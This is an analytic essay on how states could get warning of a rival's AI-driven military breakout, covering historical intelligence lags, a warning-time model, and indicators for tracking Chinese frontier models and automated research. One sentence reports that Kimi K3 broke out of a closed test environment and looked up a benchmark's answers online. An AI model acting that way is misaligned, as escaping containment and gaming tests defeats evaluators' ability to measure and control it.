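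Robert Clark, in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, gives another example of delay through disagreement. The Soviet Union began testing the SS-8 missile in 1961. Air Force analysts reasoned that because the Soviets already had a large missile and a small one, the new one must be even larger. CIA analysts disagreed, and by mid-1962 both sides were too committed to assess the evidence objectively. An outside committee broke the impasse, but the argument did not end completely until 1964, when the missile appeared in a Moscow parade and turned out to be small. Agreement among analysts is not always enough either. Clark, a CIA officer, recalled that parts of the intelligence community warned about Soviet anti-ship missiles in the early 1960s, but the Pentagon did not take the threat seriously until one sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967.

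Brandwein and Clark picked these cases to show what goes wrong, so the cases are not a representative sample. They do show that a lag of several years is possible, even for weapons that mattered a great deal to the United States.

### The flying bomb

The lag can be much shorter in wartime. In *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones (1947) says his section had all the details of the German flying bomb's performance before Christmas 1943, about six months before Germany began the attack on London in mid-June 1944. An anonymous German informant had told Britain about the research station at Peenemünde and several of its weapons in November 1939, more than four years before the attack, but that report was far too general for anyone to design a defence.

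American engineers used those details to build special fuses for anti-aircraft shells and new predictors, the machines that calculate where a gun should aim. They told Jones they could not have done it without detailed knowledge of the bomb, and that even with seven or eight months' warning the equipment was only just ready. It worked very well. According to a note to the reprinted lecture, batteries with a new American gun-laying radar shot down about 85 per cent of the flying bombs they engaged.

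Seven or eight months is a very short time to produce a new defence, and Britain had advantages that a state at peace would lack. American and British industry was already working for the war. Jones's section had learned a good deal about German methods from captured equipment, prisoners and documents. Its discoveries also allowed the Royal Air Force to bomb the launching sites, which helped to delay the attack and make it much smaller. A state at peace could not bomb a rival's drone factory to gain time without starting the war it wanted to avoid.

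There is also reason to be careful with the exact figure, because the history of this work has relied almost entirely on Jones's own memories, as Goodchild (2013) points out in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*. Goodchild argues that many more people took part than the usual account suggests. The case still shows that useful warning starts when the evidence is good enough for the response it has to support. A government can increase a research budget because of a vague report, but to build a fuse, engineers need to know how fast and how high the weapon flies. Jones held back until he could tell them, while another section raised the alarm over the German rocket too soon.

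### Usable warning time

A simple subtraction brings the two sides together. Remaining time runs from the start of a stage until the rival has fielded the force. The watching state uses up part of it before it can act:

usable warning time = remaining time − response lag

A response is possible only if it takes no longer than the usable warning time.

The table below applies this to a hardware route, first at a traditional pace and then with AI speeding up every stage. All figures are illustrative and in months, and the response lag is 12 in both cases. The count starts at automated research because a frontier model has many uses and may never lead to a weapon.

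| Stage | Length | Remaining time at its start | Usable warning time | Length with AI | Remaining time with AI | Usable warning time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 12 | 90 | 78 | 6 | 48 | 36 |
| Conversion into weapon designs | 36 | 78 | 66 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Factory retooling | 24 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Training and deployment | 18 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Suppose countermeasures take 24 months, also an illustrative figure. At the traditional pace, a watching state that notices the factories changing over has 30 months and can finish with six to spare. With AI, it has 18 months and finishes six months late. To finish in time, it would have to notice the design work, which gives it 30 months. Cutting six months from each of the last two stages is therefore enough to make the watching state depend on detecting design work, which Brandwein found almost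 impossible to see, instead of factory changes, which satellites can photograph.

Because the lag stays the same, usable warning time shrinks by a larger proportion than remaining time. At the start of training and deployment, AI cuts the illustrative remaining time by a third, from 18 months to 12, and the usable warning time from six months to nothing. Faster design accounts for 24 of the 42 months saved in total. A state that relied on early signs would lose the most months, but it would also have started with the most.

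The table assumes that the first indication comes on the day a stage starts, which is the best case for the watcher. In the slow case, the illustrative design stage lasts 36 months, the shortest interval Brandwein gave between the start of design and the first flight test. An analyst who learns of the weapon from its first test flight would have 30 months of usable warning, not the 66 months shown in the row above.

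On the software route, the subtraction can give a negative number. Suppose automated research takes six months, conversion into a working tool takes three and deployment takes one, with no factory stage, for a total of 10 months. With a 12-month lag, even a sign on the first day leads to a warning two months after the rival has fielded the capability. A sign at the start of conversion leads to a warning eight months after. These figures are illustrative too, but the warning will come after fielding whenever the lag is longer than the whole route.

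A state in that position can rely only on defences it has already prepared, such as command systems that still work when the network is down. There is precedent for this. Brandwein found that almost all American strategic counterweapons reflected recent advances in technology and broad assumptions about what the Soviet Union might do. Intelligence normally came too late to start a programme and was more useful for adjusting one already under way. He was describing a failure, but preparing on broad assumptions before specific intelligence arrives may be the only approach that works for software.

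### When stages are skipped, overlap or repeat

A rival can skip work that someone else has already done. Jones observed that most people doubt a radically new weapon will work when engineers propose it, and that these doubts add expense and delay. He argued in *The Scientific Intelligencer* that a successful demonstration removes these doubts for everyone else, who can then reject bad experiments at once. He thought the explosion at Hiroshima might have helped the Soviet bomb programme about as much as anything a spy could have supplied. A country that follows another's breakout could pass through the research stage quickly and leave few signs there, so the durations on a list should be shorter for a weapon that already exists somewhere.

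A rival may also need less new research and machinery than the model implies. Alexander found that Soviet designers avoided untried technology and reused parts wherever they could. One surface-to-air missile, the SA-6, shared components with several other missiles deployed over a span of more than ten years. A new drone made of existing motors, airframes and cameras could be built on existing assembly lines, with only its software changed. Alexander also described an exception, the T-64 tank, in which almost every subsystem was new. Weapons like that should produce the most evidence across all the stages.

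Even a new physical weapon may not require mass production. *Deploying Prototype Warfare*, a paper by the British defence company QinetiQ, reports many examples over fifty years of forces using prototypes in training and combat. A handful of prototypes would rarely amount to a breakout, but they might if each were extremely valuable, as a new sensor for finding submarines could be. In that case, an analyst waiting for a factory to switch to producing the weapon would not see that change.

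The stages follow a more fixed order when different organisations carry them out. In the Soviet system, as Alexander described it, a technology could start in an institute of the Academy of Sciences, then pass to a ministry's research institute, a design bureau and finally a factory. A formal procedure set the tasks and reviews for each step. Each handover involved contracts, approvals and new people, which gave outsiders another chance to notice the work. But some Academy institutes built products and some ministry institutes led in basic research, and this overlap was growing. A rival that put its AI researchers, weapon designers and assembly lines in one company would have fewer handovers for outsiders to observe.

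Analysts can also mistake one stage for another if they assume the rival works as they do. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, about talks on space weapons, noted that the Soviet Union developed weapons in "a somewhat different sequence of activities" from the United States. Soviet research institutes often had to build a device to show that an idea was feasible. An American who saw such a device might think design was well advanced when research was still going on. A prototype on an indicator list therefore needs a note on who built it and what they were testing.

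When stages overlap, early signs give less warning, but later signs can give as much as before. In the slow illustrative case, suppose the rival starts retooling 18 months before it finishes the design. The whole programme shrinks from 90 months to 72, and a sign at the start of automated research gives 60 months of usable warning instead of 78. A sign at the start of retooling still gives 30, because the factory work and training that follow take as long as before. Overlap mostly hurts a watcher who sees the early signs and assumes that each stage will finish before the next begins. A rival confident enough to retool early also risks having to redo some of the work if the design fails its tests.

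Repeated stages are harder to fit into the model, and they may be normal on the software route. In 1940 Germany used a radio beam system called Knickebein to guide its night bombers to British cities. Germany disguised the receiver as ordinary equipment for landing in poor visibility, so the aircraft showed no obvious new hardware. German prisoners began to mention Knickebein in March. By 21 June Jones had worked out the frequency, and a search aircraft had found the beams. Britain had enough jammers when heavy night bombing began in August.

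Germany then brought in a more accurate system, the X Apparatus. Jones's section worked out how it functioned, but a measurement error made British jamming ineffective until about the end of the year, and Coventry suffered badly in the meantime. When the Germans turned to a third system, the Y Apparatus, the British jammed it the first time the Germans relied on it. Jones had several months' warning, which he credited partly to one or two lucky guesses and partly to the anonymous report of 1939, which he had decided to trust. The response lag fell below zero because the British had prepared for the new system before it appeared.

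If a rival updated its drones or hacking tools every few weeks, its work would look more like this contest than like a missile programme. Each update would pass quickly through research, conversion and deployment, and the next would follow. A single estimate of the time remaining would soon be out of date, so the watching state would do better to track how long each cycle takes and whether its own countermeasures are keeping up.

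A programme can also stop, so an estimate of the time remaining holds only if the rival continues at the expected pace. Clark remembered reading Air Force estimates in the early 1960s that the Soviet Union would probably build a certain kind of radar for its fighters and a computerised air-defence network like the American one. By 1974, as far as anyone could tell, it had built neither. Nobody had been able to disprove the estimates, because a lack of evidence did not rule out the work. Analysts using a stage model could make the same error if they assume that a rival who has reached one stage must go on to the next.

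### Whether AI can also shorten the watcher's lag

The illustrative example assumes that AI benefits the rival but leaves the watcher as slow as before, which is probably too pessimistic. *Monitoring of War Indicators*, an early article in the CIA's journal, already suggested "analysis by electronic devices" because missiles had cut the time between a decision to attack and the attack. How much AI would help the watcher depends on what causes the watcher's delay.

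AI could help choose where to point a sensor or search far more tenders and photographs than people can, but collection often depends on physical events, such as flight tests, that AI cannot make happen sooner. American engineers listened to the Hen House radar by picking up signals that bounced off the moon, which worked only when the moon was both in the radar's beam and above the horizon in California. *Moon Bounce Elint* put the listening time at about 38 hours a month, even if the radar had run continuously and swept in every direction.

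Analysis is more promising, although Brandwein did not expect more people or "computing machines" to speed it up, because breakthroughs came from a few gifted analysts who worked at their own pace. He was thinking of 1960s computers. Today's AI models can propose explanations and check them against the data, which is much closer to what those analysts did. The decisive step in the Hen House case was showing that only a radar of that size, facing that way, could have produced the low-frequency signal. A model could probably make that comparison quickly. It might also have included a low frequency among the possibilities from the start, unless it had been trained mainly on the work of American radar engineers and reproduced their preference for higher frequencies.

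The direct evidence on using AI for warning concerns wars and political crises. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed officials, academics and companies for *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* and found no system that could consistently predict such events with high accuracy. They thought AI was more useful for tracking indicators across larger amounts of data and for setting out possible consequences immediately after a shock. The tools they reviewed gave less specific forecasts over longer periods. Some scored a country's instability years in advance, while those that predicted where an event would occur usually covered no more than the next few weeks. Warning of an AI military breakout requires forecasts that are both long-range and specific.

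Models have improved greatly since that report appeared in April 2025, so its findings on their accuracy are probably out of date. Its findings on data remain more relevant. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most collections of conflict data held only a few dozen cases, and a breakout has no past cases. They also warned that a rival could hide or corrupt the data. A rival with good AI could do this on a large scale, for instance by inventing plausible civilian orders for a motor factory.

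Faster analysis alone may not be enough. Suppose analysis takes four of the 12 months in the illustrative lag, and AI removes all four. In the fast hardware case, a sign at retooling would then give 22 months of usable warning, two short of the 24 that countermeasures need. On the software route, the first sign would give two months' warning instead of coming two months late, which could be enough to disconnect some systems or repair a known weakness. To get the full 24 months in the fast hardware case, the watching state would have to halve its lag to six months, probably by saving some of that time on agreement and distribution.

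Brandwein most wanted to fix those two steps. AI could make agreement quicker by showing which assumption divides two groups, such as the Air Force's belief that the next Soviet missile had to be bigger. It could also create false agreement, because if three agencies put the same reports into the same model, their matching answers count as roughly one opinion. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected that people would always have to validate the information and know its source. A government is unlikely to move forces or cut off trade until they have.

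Secrecy is one obstacle to passing on the result. Brandwein's agency told senior officials how accurate a missile was but seldom why, and security rules kept the details from the engineers who could have used them. AI can write a version for each reader, but officials still have to decide who may read it. They could do this in advance by giving security clearances to the engineers who would build the countermeasures. Jones's section avoided part of the delay by directing its own sources, interpreting what they found and taking the results straight to the commanders who needed them.

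## Frontier models and automated research

Much of the evidence about a rival's frontier models is public. Chinese laboratories publish test scores, sell access to their models and often release the weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. But a capable model is weak evidence of a military breakout, since a company that only wants to sell chatbots needs one too. Signs of automated research would be stronger evidence, because a rival that automates research could shorten the stages that follow, but most of those signs are visible only inside the laboratory.

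### What an outsider can measure

Test scores are the usual starting point. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that surveys AI every year, recorded a rating of 1,503 for Anthropic in March 2026 and 1,449 for the Chinese company Alibaba. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58 per cent of the time. Such a leaderboard can show that a rival has joined the leading group, but not that it leads in something voters hardly ever ask about, such as missile guidance.

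Tests with fixed answers become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to last for years. An indicator that names a particular test therefore needs an expiry date.

Scores can also mislead analysts about where an ability came from. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a closed test environment in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has alleged that Moonshot secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to the news site Forkast. If he is right, K3's scores partly reflect Anthropic's research, and Moonshot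 may find it harder to overtake the leading models than to follow them. A distilled model could still write flight-control software for a weapons bureau.

K3 was weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. When it appeared in July 2026, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text leaderboard, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British government's AI testers, UK AISI, and their American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and measured how far it got towards taking control. K3 never reached the last step, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached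 it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. A state watching a rival needs separate tests like these for each military skill it worries about.

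Testing a rival's model also requires a way round its safeguards. The testers had the American models' safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. They hardly faced this problem with K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If Moonshot trained its next model to refuse such requests and kept the weights to itself, foreign testers would measure only what the model did not refuse to do.

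Chips, data centres and electricity are the main physical evidence. Analysts can estimate a country's stock of chips from factory output and trade records, although smuggling makes these estimates too low. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling equipment, and the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. But analysts can't tell from the images whether a data centre trains software for drone swarms or serves a shopping app.

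Military work does not have to happen at a large site either. Forkast puts K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes and points out that anyone can copy them to machines cut off from the internet. A Chinese military institute could use K3 that way without Moonshot or any foreign agency knowing.

A rival's researchers are harder to hide than its files, because analysts can follow who publishes, who speaks at conferences and who changes employer. They will miss researchers who went straight from university into secret work. Staff numbers will also become a less useful indicator as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory could then double its output without hiring anyone.

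### DeepSeek-R1 and surprise through algorithms

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced four weeks later, scores 138.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for R1 and about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, almost 90 times as many.

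GPT-4, from March 2023, took about five times as much computing to train as R1 but rates nearly 14 points lower. An analyst who ranked laboratories by the size of their training runs would have put DeepSeek behind where OpenAI had been two years earlier.

DeepSeek's R1 shocked financial markets and the technology industry. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable proxies for AI progress. It quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests the intelligence agencies had not warned them. DeepSeek's developers attributed R1's success partly to better algorithms.

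R1 surprised officials because they had missed that a laboratory short of chips could stay within a few months of the frontier. Some of them then overestimated what DeepSeek had achieved. OpenAI's o1, released a month before R1, scores about three points higher on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek had also already made its efficiency public by publishing V3, which took a similarly small amount of computing, on 24 December 2024. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, it found them behind American ones in performance, security and even cost.

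Tracking each laboratory's score per unit of training compute, and updating it with every release, would have helped. This indicator is now most useful for Moonshot, whose president, Yutong Zhang, told an audience at Davos that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency, Fortune (2026) reports. Moonshot claims that K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from a unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If so, an analyst who judged the company by its chips alone would underrate it by about that factor. K3 caused a second surprise for much the same reason. Axios reports that American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

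The indicator depends on knowing how much computing went into a model, which a secretive laboratory would not disclose. Apart from the issue R1 raises, computing power also limits how many copies of a model a laboratory can run at once and how many experiments those copies can carry out, so chip counts should be a better guide to automated research than to the quality of a single model.

### How a released model can understate its maker's ability

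Even a thorough test of a released model measures only what its maker chose to release. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista 2026, Reuters) reported that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the practice environments in which it learned by trial and error, while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent.

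The difference is larger than it looks, because the released model failed twice as many tasks as the unreleased one. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on the same test, so an outsider who compared only released models would have put DeepSeek ahead, even though Moonshot already had the stronger model.

Moonshot itself disclosed the uncut version, saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a sensible precaution, and American laboratories also restrict their strongest hacking models. But a state that wanted to keep a hacking tool for itself would do the same, so the cut is weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. An analyst should worry more if a laboratory made such a cut without announcing it, or passed the uncut version to a military unit.

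Foreign testers may soon encounter more weakened models. Baptista reports that a week before the release, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. If officials applied the rules to model weights, every Chinese laboratory would have a legal reason to weaken the version that foreigners can download.

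Foreigners can still estimate the hidden ability. K3 solved only 33.3 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test, so its successor gained about 57 points with the hacking material and 48 without it. Most of the improvement apparently came from general coding skill, which foreigners can test. Coding skill is only a rough guide to hacking ability, because K3 coded well in July but hacked poorly. Testers could also retrain the open weights on hacking material and see how much ability came back.

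Analysts should treat a released model's score as a minimum estimate of what its developer can build. AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an American model four months older, but it tested the weakened version of K3.1 Pro. The full version may have been closer to the frontier.

### How far behind China is

CAISI and Epoch AI both estimated the gap in May 2026, and CAISI's figure was about twice Epoch AI's. On 1 May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The model was the most capable Chinese one CAISI had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On 29 May Edwards and Emberson (2026) reported for Epoch AI, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since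 January, up slightly from the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October.

The two estimates measure different things. CAISI tested one Chinese model with its own set of tasks. Edwards and Emberson tracked whichever open model was best at the time, and several of the strongest, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, did not come from DeepSeek.

Converting points into months causes as much trouble as choosing the model. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of eight points. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points would take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An analyst who instead asks when a closed model first reached the open model's score can get a much shorter gap, because the top score rose by eight points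 in under four months in Epoch AI's table, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

The gap also shifts with every release. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, it was about six points behind the leader. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost eight points although nothing had changed in China. In July the timing made China look better. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that K3 appeared a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, and warns readers not to take the scores at face value. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the measure Raschka used, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

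A watching state should choose one method of estimating the gap and keep to it, because a change in the gap is more informative than the figure itself. Rough estimates can still be useful for planning. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) used eight months as the typical lag in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, roughly fits that prediction, at least on AISI's practice networks. A cautious planner would assume a lag of three or four months for public models, and a shorter one for models that a Chinese laboratory keeps private.

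### What automated research would look like from outside

Fist and colleagues define automated AI research broadly, as any use of AI to speed up AI research and development, and call it "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire process. By the broad definition, the leading American laboratories already automate AI research, and the leading Chinese ones almost certainly do too. An indicator therefore has to measure how much of the work AI does and how much it speeds up the research.

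Research requires engineering, which includes coding and running experiments, and what researchers call taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Fist and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the engineering tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. They find less evidence on taste, but it also suggests improvement. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time.

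Automated AI research matters for a breakout because it would produce better models sooner and because the same system could then turn to military problems. The move to military problems is not automatic, since drone research, for example, eventually requires testing physical drones, while AI research is done on computers.

A laboratory that automated its research would probably keep more computing power for itself, because it would need chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. Unless it could buy enough new chips, it would have to take them from its customers, who would notice slower service, tighter limits or higher prices. Its electricity use might also change. Fewer people use chatbots at night, but AI researchers would run around the clock, so a site that switched from serving customers to research should draw power more evenly through the day. An ordinary training run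 also continues day and night, often for weeks, so steady power use alone would not show that a laboratory had automated its research.

Faster research should also widen the gap between the models a laboratory uses internally and those it releases, unless the laboratory releases models more often. Fist and colleagues describe how such a gap could concentrate power in a company. A foreign agency might learn of the gap from a former employee, or notice it when a laboratory released a model far better than its last. Laboratories also hold models back to test their safety, or because the models cost too much to run for the public.

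Faster improvement in released models is easier to observe, and Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year provides a baseline. But progress comes in bursts. Models gained eight points between November 2025 and March 2026, a rate of about 26 points a year. An analyst watching only those months would have reported that progress had nearly doubled in speed, even though the trend over the whole period since September 2024 was a straight line.

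Waiting for a clearer signal uses up warning time. If progress doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the difference after six months would be seven points. Epoch AI's error range for GPT-5.5 alone is more than ten points wide, from 155.4 to 165.8. An analyst would need several models, and probably about a year, to be confident of a doubling. In the previous section's fast hardware example, the automated research stage lasted only six months.

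The classic sign of secret work is that researchers stop publishing, but commercial secrecy has made this sign much weaker in AI. OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2022 Google published its findings on how models improve with scale. Fist and colleagues describe disclosure by American developers since then as minimal. A foreign analyst who took that silence as evidence of a military programme would have raised a false alarm. Silence would be stronger evidence at a laboratory that has been publishing, such as Moonshot, which released a technical report on K3 and parts of the software it uses to run the model. Even then, Moonshot might have stopped because it thought it was giving away too much to DeepSeek.

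### How hard it is to measure from inside

Two cases from autumn 2026 suggest that even people with access to a laboratory struggle to say how much AI is speeding up its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on tasks with a clear goal about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

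Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also judged that Anthropic's own risk report, published in August, had understated the acceleration, even though the two organizations had access to much of the same information.

According to Fist and colleagues, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration across the field as of August 2026. Both findings can be right, since one company can speed up without moving the whole index much, and METR's assessment came two or three months later. But a state that relied on the public index would have learned of the change at Anthropic late, if at all.

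Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

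The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Diminishing returns to research effort could reconcile his remark with the October finding, which it seems to contradict. Fist and colleagues say such diminishing returns are one reason even full automation might only continue the present trend. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could depend heavily on AI just to keep up its old pace. It is also possible that something changed in those weeks, or that Kavukcuoglu spoke less carefully than the company's researchers.

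A watching state should distrust any single measure. It can easily ask a spy what share of a lab's code AI writes, but at Google DeepMind a high share came with no measurable speed-up. A lab's internal chart of capability over time would be much better evidence. Analysts might learn more from one stolen copy than from a year of satellite photographs, though they would still have to work out whether AI or extra chips had caused any rise in capability.

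### Proposals for watching Chinese AI

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress have made the most specific public proposals for collecting such evidence. They want the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to assign collectors to Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and lead researchers, to the laboratories' computer systems, and to the chip and IT companies that serve them. A single organisation, with its staff in one place, would combine the agencies' work. Its analysts would have access to all the raw intercepts and agents' reports, and the agencies would hire private AI specialists to help interpret them.

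The report proposes a classified presidential memorandum to set up an analysis effort. One purpose would be "indications and warning analysis" of when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk. The same analysts would also look for evasion of chip export controls and broken promises about managing AI risks.

This design would address the delays that Brandwein described, because analysts who share an office and raw reports should agree sooner and need fewer formal steps to pass on their findings. But with wider access, one spy in the new organisation could expose far more sources. The proposal also doesn't specify what the analysts should look for. "Imminent risks" is about as hard to test as "the rival diverts AI computing to military research", so the organisation would need a list of indicators before it could give useful warning.

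A second proposal, from Fist and colleagues, is that American agencies use intercepts, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply chain records to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The main aim is to support a future agreement on AI, because no inspection system can work if one side has a large undeclared data centre. The same information would be equally useful for warning of a breakout.

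They compare this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material. The comparison works for finding a site, because a big data centre, like an enrichment plant, needs a lot of power and equipment. It is weaker for judging what the site is used for. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and experts know roughly how much a bomb takes. AI chips have many civilian uses, and the R1 case suggests that the number needed for a given model can fall sharply within two years. Devices that infer what a data centre is doing from its power draw are at an early stage, and someone would have to install them inside the building. By one optimistic count that the report cites, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways of verifying AI use.

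The institute recommends that American companies voluntarily publish how the size of their research staff is changing, how they divide their computing between research and customers, how often people review the AI's work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. These figures could help analysts estimate how often each sign has an innocent cause, because they would show what automated research looks like in a laboratory that is not preparing a breakout. Chinese analysts watching America would get the same benefit.

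### Testable indicators

The tables below list indicators based on this evidence. All the numbers are illustrative. A reassuring sign to include alongside these indicators would be a laboratory giving outside customers a growing share of its computing. The first table covers frontier model capability.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model beats every public American model on at least three of five tests whose questions foreign evaluators keep secret | Commercial competition, or a lucky release date | Whether it keeps the lead for 90 days |
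| A laboratory reaches a given index score with a tenth of the training computing that any earlier model needed | A shortage of chips forces the company to be efficient | Whether it publishes the method |
| A released model scores at least 20 points lower on hacking tests than its coding score would predict, and its maker gives no reason | Safety filtering, or export rules | Whether a state body has an uncut version |
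| A laboratory that released the weights of its last three models withholds the next one for six months and sells no access to it | Poor results, or a change of business plan | Whether staff and electricity use at the laboratory fall |
| Known sites add enough chips within six months to double the country's largest possible training run | Stockpiling before new export controls, or a new public cloud service | Whether outside customers can rent the new capacity |

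The second table covers automated research.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| For two quarters in a row, a laboratory tightens customers' usage limits while electricity use at its sites rises by at least 20 per cent | It is training its next commercial model | Whether a new product follows within six months |
| Night-time electricity use at a site stays within 5 per cent of daytime use for 90 days, after years of following customers' habits | A long training run, or new customers abroad | Customer traffic over the same period |
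| Two independent sources describe an internal model that has been solving problems beyond the laboratory's best public model for more than six months | Safety testing, or high running costs | Whether the laboratory's researchers use the model every day |
| A laboratory's models gain twice as many index points in 12 months as in the previous 12 | More chips, distillation or a single good idea | Gains per unit of computing |
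| At least five of 20 named researchers stop publishing and attending foreign conferences within six months | Commercial secrecy, travel limits or promotion | Whether the five worked on the same subject |
| A laboratory halves its hiring of research engineers while its computing for experiments doubles | A hiring freeze, or work sent to contractors | Job advertisements at its contractors |

Several of these indicators share innocent causes. A large training run could both tighten customers' usage limits and flatten the daily pattern of electricity use, so an analyst who saw both should count them as little more than one sign. Five researchers going silent would be better corroboration, because a training run gives them no reason to stop attending conferences.

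## Turning AI capability into weapon designs

Turning the findings of automated research into a weapon usually takes six steps. The armed forces state a requirement, designers get access to classified data and simulators, AI proposes designs, a simulator evaluates them, engineers build a prototype, and a crew tests it on a range. AI can greatly shorten the design and simulation steps but speeds up the other four much less, so those four largely determine how long the process takes and how much an outsider can see.

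### From a requirement to a test range

The Chinese navy might want a drone that can find a ship after jamming has cut the drone's radio link. An AI model could write a hundred such requirements in a minute, but officers have to choose one, and their choice depends on war plans and on which service gets the money. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI interviewed senior American security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

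The designers then need data that no public model was trained on, such as recordings of American jammers, and a simulator that predicts how a ship's radar would pick up the drone. To use AI on such data, an institute needs chips on a secret network and permission to run a model there. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, complained in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that American defence organisations could hardly use the most powerful models, mainly because of slow procurement rules and a lack of computing infrastructure. They thought Chinese AI companies already worked much more closely with China's armed forces.

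AI has its biggest advantage in proposing designs. Generous and colleagues compare costs for a codebreaking problem. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might cost about a million dollars for one long-shot idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, a million dollars pays for more than three million attempts, so AI would be better value even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

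This reasoning works only if answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues think that is true of codebreaking, some explosives design and methods for identifying undersea vehicles. A computer can check a codebreaking method conclusively by trying it on a message whose contents are already known. For the other two, the easy check is a simulation or old recordings. If the simulator contains an error, a search through millions of designs is likely to find designs that look good only because of it.

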